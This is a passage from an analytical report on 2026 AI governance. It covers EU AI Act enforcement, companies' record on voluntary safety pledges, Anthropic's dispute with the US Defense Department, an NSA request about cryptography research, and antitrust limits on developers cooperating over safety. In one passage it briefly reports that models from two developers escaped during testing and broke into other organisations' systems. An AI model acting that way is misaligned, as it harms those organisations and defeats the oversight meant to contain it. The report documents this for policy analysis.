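The legal duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. A company with inadequate safety measures can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

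The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data, a year after the duty took effect. Some of them may not have been in breach, because the EU AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

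In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the binding requests. Several Chinese companies had also received them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission can therefore question developers that never agreed to the common position, which no one could do under the White House or Seoul commitments.

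OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole Code before their models broke into other organisations' systems. But those models escaped during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that gets out of a test environment. The Seoul commitments have a wider scope on paper, covering the period before release and, "as appropriate", training, but no regulator can enforce them.

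By late November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the two companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

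The Code's wording also makes compliance hard to judge. More than a year after companies had signed the Code, it was still unclear what one commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for managing severe risks, required. A report on that commitment, published by the Commission in October 2026, recommends a detailed checklist, which should make it easier to tell whether a company has complied.

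Campaigners wanted the Commission to move quickly. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI developers, as saying that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The six-month mark falls in early February 2027.

### Why companies kept some promises and not others

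Cost partly explains which commitments have been kept. All 16 White House signatories reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models, but only five published the results of safety evaluations. A promise to pause could be the most expensive to keep, and leading developers have backed away from it.

But companies also failed to keep some promises that would have cost them little. A large company can write a safety framework at little expense, yet eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published a full one by the end of 2025. Half of the White House signatories scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although such schemes are common in the software industry. These companies may be less concerned about the expense than about what outsiders would find.

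More generally, developers have a poor early record of keeping promises to give outsiders access. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found evidence that only OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing non-public information about risks with the US government. This record is a reason to be cautious about the outside checks in the 2026 accord, at least until the auditors have started work.

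Companies are probably also more likely to keep promises that outsiders can easily check. Anyone could see which companies had not published a framework by February 2025, and most of the companies that ever published one had done so by then. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a company screens its staff for people who might steal model weights. However, studies that rely on public documents will always find more evidence that companies kept the visible promises, so they can't show how much worse companies do on the others.

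A vague promise can look easier to keep. On one of the four parts of the White House promise to research risks to society, only two companies showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Scores averaged about 69% on the other three parts, which were advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other actions worked against the goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. By contrast, only two companies met the more exact requirement to test their models for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. However, no company earned credit for helping citizens to understand AI, which is also a vague promise.

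Whether a company has signed a commitment is, by itself, a poor guide to its safety work. For the 2026 AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral came last although it had signed the Seoul commitments and the whole EU Code, while Meta, which had refused the Code, came fourth.

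The grades measure safety practices in general, so they don't directly test whether companies kept these commitments. They also partly reflect the institute's outlook, because companies can gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Mistral replied that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. An earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), cautioned that it judged companies partly on self-governance, which is less common in China, where the state already regulates advanced AI.

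Legal backing may matter more than any of these factors, but the evidence is still thin. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta did so even though it had refused the Code, which suggests the law influenced it more than the joint commitment did. The new frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who could stop a release. Legal deadlines seem able to make companies publish more, but the Commission has not yet shown that it can make a developer hold back a model.

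## What happens when a government puts pressure on developers?

In February 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models, and punished the company when it refused. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the day the punishment began. Later that year the National Security Agency (NSA), the department's code-making and code-breaking agency, reportedly asked both companies to pause some of their cryptography research. They responded with a joint statement in December. The government had a contract to award in the first case and nothing comparable in the second, which explains much of the difference in how the companies responded.

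### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

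The demand soon became general policy. In a memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He also judged that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", according to the forum essay *When the court said Orwellian*, which quotes the memo.

Anthropic had a different reason for each restriction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital and offered to help make them more reliable, but the department did not take up the offer. He objected to mass surveillance because he thought the law was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web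 browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The department mainly argued that elected leaders and their officials should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer accepted that a company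 may criticise the government and decline its business.

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it.

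The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and signed a formal designation on 3 March. These measures went much further than cancelling a contract. Anthropic told an appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

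The negotiations continued anyway. On 4 March, a day after the designation and five days after Hegseth had called his decision final, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They reached no agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### The agreement OpenAI reached

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, listed three uses that the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. Anthropic had refused the first two. The companies therefore largely agreed on what the military should not do with their models, but disagreed about how a contract should prevent it.

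| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **General rule** | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No fully autonomous weapons for now, even if they are lawful | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires a human |
| **Surveillance of Americans** | No mass surveillance, even if it is lawful | Limits based on existing law, with a ban on deliberate surveillance added on 2 March |
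| **Technical control** | None after delivery | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and has security-cleared staff involved |

OpenAI argued that its contract referred to the laws and policies of the time, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies later. That doesn't address Amodei's complaint that the law was already too weak. The addition of 2 March partly addresses it by also banning surveillance with purchased personal data. But the addition covers only "deliberate" surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

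OpenAI had a stronger argument about enforcement. It said that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon, which a cloud-only contract does not permit, and that its own software could detect forbidden uses. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or block a use it had prohibited.

One of the government's arguments about Anthropic is hard to reconcile with its use of OpenAI's model. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not do so after delivering the model. OpenAI has more of the technical control that Michael feared, because it can update its safeguards while the department is using its model. The department may have cared less about that control than about OpenAI accepting the words "all lawful purposes".

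### Support from rivals

OpenAI told the government that its designation of Anthropic was wrong, asked officials to resolve the dispute, and asked them to offer the same terms to every AI company. But in an internal memo that The Information published in early March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Less than five months later, both companies endorsed "Pacing the Frontier".

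Staff at rival companies gave Anthropic clearer support. On 13 March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations filed a second brief three days later. OpenAI's contract was already two weeks old, and the briefs could not undo it.

A company also gives up less by supporting a competitor in court than by joining it in turning down a contract. Every company that sells to the government benefits if courts limit the use of supply chain designations. A joint refusal in February would have required OpenAI to give up business it could have had immediately.

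### Two court rulings

Two courts have reached different conclusions about the designation. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier but found no legal basis for measures as broad as the ban on contractors' other dealings with the company.

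On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case about a different law. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that good intentions make no difference. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, saying that a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the law covers.

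The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government (myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request.

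The government has found it difficult to do without Anthropic. In April, while the designation was in dispute, the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills. The president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, but four days after losing in Washington, the company signed the White House accord with him.

### What a rival gains by accepting

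An invented example shows why a joint refusal is hard to sustain. A government offering a contract worth 6 demands that two developers, A and B, drop a safety limit. If both refuse, the government needs their models enough to accept the limit, and it splits the contract between them. If only one complies, that company gets the whole contract. Dropping the limit lowers a company's payoff by 2, for instance because some of its best researchers leave. As before, A's payoff comes first.

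| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A accepts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A refuses, B gets 3 by refusing too and 4 by accepting. If A accepts, B gets nothing by refusing and 1 by accepting. Both companies therefore accept and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a company escapes it only if dropping the limit would cost it more than half the value of the contract.

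Now suppose both companies care more about the limit, so that each loses 4 by dropping it. Each would then refuse regardless of what the other did. But the government then threatens any company that refuses alone with a penalty of 5.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | −5, 2 |
| **A accepts** | 2, −5 | −1, −1 |

The government's threat turns the choice into a stag hunt. Both companies still prefer a joint refusal, but each should refuse only if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to do the same. If neither is that confident, both give in, and the government never has to carry out its threat. In Anthropic's case, the possible losses it described to the court exceeded the value of its agreement with the department, so a rival had good reason to fear being next.

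OpenAI's request for equal terms could in principle have helped the companies hold out together. If the government in the first table had to offer A whatever terms B accepted, A would accept too, because 1 is better than nothing. B would then get only 1 by accepting, instead of 4, and would do better to hold out for 3. But the companies would need this guarantee before anyone signed, and OpenAI asked for it as part of its own deal. The guarantee also fails if A cares so much about the limit that it would refuse the terms, because B then keeps the whole contract, much as OpenAI gained an agreement that Anthropic did not.

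Both tables apply only if the government has no supplier other than A and B. If a third developer had no objection to the demand, a joint refusal by A and B would be useless, which is why Hegseth's remark about other suppliers was a strong bargaining move. A refusal can work only if it includes every developer whose models the government considers good enough.

Hegseth's January rule also strengthened his position because his negotiators could say they had no authority to accept less than "any lawful use". All the developers faced the same demand, which might have united them, but the department still negotiated each contract separately, so each company could gain by settling first.

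### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

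Accounts of what the NSA asked for differ slightly. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to leave such work to small, defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency.

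The two companies published a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) reproduces in full. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were strengthening safeguards to stop those and their other models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They promised to move their own systems to newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers by mid-2027.

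They did not announce a pause or mention the NSA's request. They defended their testing by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, but did not say that officials could decide what they studied.

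This was not a flat refusal, though. IRIB News' *هشدار NSA به اوپنایآی و آنتروپیک درباره تحقیقات رمزنگاری با هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian summary of American and British reporting, says that OpenAI told its researchers to stop work that might break cryptographic algorithms and concentrated that work in smaller groups. If that is right, OpenAI had already done much of what the narrower request asked for.

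The companies' argument about adversaries is also in some tension with their support for pacing, because opponents of a slowdown make the same argument, that rivals abroad would continue anyway. The companies could reply that engineers can replace weak cryptography once they know about it, so this research helps defenders in a way that a more capable model may not.

### Why they answered together in December

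No contract depended on the companies' answer. A developer that paused while its rival continued would have lost research time without gaining any customers. The companies also had similar problems, because both had found weaknesses and needed to reassure the public that their models would not break into people's bank accounts. They gave up fairly little by making their promises, since either company might have restricted access to its findings about weaknesses even if the other had not.

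The government also wanted the companies to agree. Earlier that week, seemingly conflicting warnings from officials and companies had confused even security experts, and investors had sold cryptocurrencies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements of 5 December to calm these fears, and that the White House promoted the joint statement on social media. The episode is weak evidence that rivals will stand together against a government, because the companies united on a question where the government needed a common message and left their one apparent disagreement with it implicit.

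The NSA made its request privately, which may also have helped. Because the ultimatum and Amodei's refusal in February were public, either side would have been embarrassed to give way. A private request leaves more room for compromise, but it can also divide companies, because neither can be sure what the other has said and officials can exaggerate how willing the other is. Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this danger at least by the time they wrote a joint statement, since each then knew what the other would say in public.

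A government can unite companies more directly by asking them for a joint answer, as the White House did when it told three of them to agree on standards among themselves. According to The Standard, officials at a 3 December meeting gave all six signatories of the accord the same deadlines and repeated the government's view that the cryptography findings posed no immediate and widespread threat. The shared deadlines meant that no company could win better terms by settling early.

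A shared text also lets officials hold every signatory to the same commitments. On 5 December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called on the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". The accord's language is general enough for officials to appeal to it in disputes that the signatories may not have expected, though it contains no promise to pause research.

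### A safety limit or a private veto?

A company that declines to sell on certain terms doesn't have a veto over public policy if the government can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government's complaint was stronger in the short term because the military was already using Claude for operational planning and other critical work and expected to need up to six months to replace it.

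The complaint would be much stronger if developers took a common position. If every frontier developer refused to allow a lawful military use, the refusal would succeed because it left an elected government with no alternative. People who wanted OpenAI to stand with Anthropic in February therefore need to explain why developers should have the final say on these two uses.

That reason is easier to give for autonomous weapons, because Amodei's case rested mainly on whether the models were reliable. The department already tests each Claude model before using it, so both sides could have tried to resolve the disagreement with test results. If a model often chose the wrong targets in tests, pressure to drop the restriction would undermine a safety limit. The developers would have a weaker case for keeping the restriction if the model proved as reliable as trained soldiers.

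Mass surveillance is a harder case because better testing can't settle how much privacy Americans should have. That is normally a question for Congress, but Congress may take years to act, and a company can reasonably refuse to take part in the meantime. If all the developers refused together, they would in effect set the policy for everyone, so they would have a stronger case for jointly asking Congress to change the law than for refusing together.

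The effect also depends on the kind of pressure. A government can buy from a competitor and keep control of its own policy while the first company keeps its limit. If it also tries to cut that company off from other customers, it discourages limits throughout the industry. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials made this argument in October, warning that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation. The September ruling adds to the worry because the majority counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulation, although this is a common way of making models safer. The majority answered that the department reasonably feared Claude might refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. A department planning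 a military operation does need to know what its software will do, whatever the supplier's motives.

In the cryptography case, the government wanted more restraint than the developers did. The NSA may know better than the developers which systems are vulnerable and what foreign agencies have already discovered, so it had a good reason to ask that fewer people work on attacks. But its job also includes breaking codes, and it might prefer to keep a useful weakness to itself. On 2 December it publicly called for everyone to upgrade their encryption immediately, which counts against that suspicion because the upgrade would remove the weakness.

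## Is a joint safety position a cartel?

In September 2026 the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on safety standards among themselves. The same government enforces antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition, usually by raising prices or restricting supply. Developers who agree to improve their models more slowly are restricting supply, even if their only motive is safety. They take much less legal risk if they jointly ask the government to slow them all down.

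### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every business contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they accept no justification for them. The main examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output.

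Suppose two developers agree not to release any model above a certain capability level for six months. Under the per se rule, a customer who sued them would have to prove the agreement and a resulting loss, but not that the agreement was unreasonable. Under the rule of reason, the customer would also have to show harm to competition, and the developers could point to benefits. A customer who wins collects three times the loss. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, so leniency from one doesn't bind the others.

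Both tests require an agreement. A developer that slows down on its own does not break section 1, and neither does one that sees its rivals slow down and independently decides to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit can't go ahead on parallel behaviour alone. The plaintiff must also allege facts that suggest an agreement.

Safety is a weak defence to a US antitrust claim because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code stopped its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without considering whether it was true, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself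 was harmful.

Developers who said that racing was too dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. They might do better to argue that cooperation makes the market possible, because customers won't trust powerful models at all without common safeguards. Courts have accepted similar reasoning for sports leagues, whose teams can't play one another without agreeing on some rules. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that a court might be more lenient towards AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider that a case could last years.

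### Asking the government together

Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would ruin a rival. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the first, from 1961, truckers sued a group of railways that had campaigned for laws against heavy trucks. The court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to influence legislation, whatever the motive. In the second, from 1965, the court applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials.

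"Pacing the Frontier" is very probably lawful because it asked the US government for help, and so is the open-weights letter. But two later cases limit the protection in ways that matter for AI developers.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a private association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep a competitor's plastic tubing out of the association's model safety code. Although many states routinely adopted that code as law, the Supreme Court held that influencing a private standards body was different from petitioning a government. SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would also be private. If its founders used it to exclude competitors, they could not count on the antitrust immunity for petitioning a government, even if the government later adopted SAFA's rules.

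The other case, from 1990, concerned lawyers in Washington, D.C., who refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted to change government policy, but the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal per se. Developers that jointly refused to sell to the Defense Department could face the same charge. They could reply that they were defending a limit on military use of AI, not seeking more money, but the risk would be considerable. Antitrust law is another reason rivals would have found it hard to stand with Anthropic in February 2026.

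### From incident reports to a cap on progress

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) examined several ways developers could cooperate and thought most would probably survive a legal challenge. The table below extends that analysis into a ranking. The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgement.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
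|---|---|---|
| Petitioning the government together | Very low | Noerr-Pennington protects it |
| Sharing incident reports and known weaknesses | Low | Enforcers have accepted similar sharing in cybersecurity |
| Testing one another's models | Low, but higher for unreleased models | Access may reveal a rival's plans |
| Writing common safety standards | Low to moderate | Standards can shut out competitors |
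| Separate contracts with one auditor, who can trigger pauses | High | One company's failed test stops another company's work |
| A direct agreement to pause after a failed test | Very high | Competitors agree to limit output |
| An agreed release schedule or cap on progress | Highest | Competitors limit output even when no model has failed a test |

OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried the third kind. In 2025 each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on those already public. Testing unreleased models would reveal more about safety, but each company would also learn more about what its competitor is about to sell.

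The rows on pausing come from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead analyses in detail. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. The version in which each developer decides for itself whether to pause carries little legal risk, but a court may well treat a contract between developers as an illegal limit on output.

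In the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This looks less like a cartel, and the developers could reasonably argue that the rule of reason applies because the auditor is independent and uses objective tests. But a court could still treat the separate contracts as a single agreement, because each developer promises to stop when a competitor's model fails. The fourth version, a law that requires pauses, raises no antitrust problem because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with anyone.

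Felstead's 2026 article points out that, in race models, a pause is more likely to hold if developers make firm commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defectors. Each of these measures also helps a plaintiff prove that the developers had an agreement, so antitrust law is most likely to condemn the kind of pause that is most likely to hold.

Conditional commitments have a similar problem. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. A statement like this could help companies stop racing and moderate their pace, but it also resembles an offer to competitors. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to explain the terms on which the company would end a price war. Valassis settled,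 although the FTC never alleged that it had an agreement with its competitor.

### What happened to four carmakers

The US government has investigated companies before for taking a joint position on public protection. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced an agreement with California to cut emissions from new cars. Its terms were stricter than the national rules the first Trump administration was planning. Trump attacked the companies on Twitter in August, and the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into whether they had colluded.

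Makan Delrahim, who ran the department's antitrust division, argued that popular goals do not excuse collusion. John Elias, an official in the division, later told Congress that its political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president's tweets. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. In August 2020 the four companies and Volvo each signed a separate binding agreement with California.

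No court ruled on the deal, so the outcome doesn't establish that such agreements are legal. The carmakers also dealt with a regulator and accepted a minimum standard that each was free to exceed. Developers agreeing on pace would have neither advantage. A cap on AI progress would stop every developer from offering something better.

The inquiry also shows how a government can use antitrust law against a joint position it dislikes. The carmakers were investigated for about five months over their agreement to reduce emissions. Developers in 2026 faced a president who opposed a slowdown, so their lawyers had reason to worry even about agreements that would probably have survived in court.

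### The law in Europe

A waiver from Washington would not protect developers elsewhere. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". Unlike section 1, it exempts a restrictive agreement if the companies can show that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A pause that lasted only as long as an investigation needed would be easier to defend than a permanent cap.

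In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. By the same logic, AI developers who agreed not to offer stronger safeguards than one another would risk a fine, even if their shared standard sounded responsible.

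European enforcers have shown little support for reducing competition in AI. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's top antitrust official sees competition as a way to reduce risk.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They say the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for triple damages and a court order for the companies to stop, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

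The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, but they call the companies' cooperation a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility for its own products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. This concession keeps the case outside Noerr-Pennington. Their central argument, which closely follows *Professional Engineers*, is that the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

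The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public evidence, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance, and so argue that the companies made their agreement "in public". They also cite Amodei's statement that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan explains that the plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

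If that argument succeeds, companies will have a reason not to ask whether their cooperation is legal. But the plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed different parts of the essay. The vagueness that made the September position weak as policy could therefore help the defendants in court.

The plaintiffs could point to Anthropic's later six-week delay in training its next model as the slowdown they had predicted. Anthropic could reply that it would have waited regardless of what its rivals did. Proof that several companies had delayed by similar amounts after private talks would be much more damaging.

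The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take the claims against it to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off. That decision was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

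### Does anyone need a waiver?

Amodei and Altman seemed to disagree about the law partly because they were discussing different activities. Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver for the three companies to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. That is probably right for talks about tests and incidents, but it does not mean the companies could legally agree on how fast to improve their models.

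The administration's two antitrust agencies responded differently. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Its acting antitrust chief had said in April his staff were watching how AI companies worked together but were open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September Stanley Woodward, who then led the department's antitrust work, invited developers to bring it specific concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Woodward thought existing law could accommodate safety work,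 and that the department was considering new guidance.

Two enforcers from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the antitrust division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that the law already permits legitimate work on security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws cover dangerous products. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, according to the summary of his view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

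These answers are persuasive for security work but less so for pacing, because they don't account for what a company may lose by slowing down first.

The scope of the request was also in dispute. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

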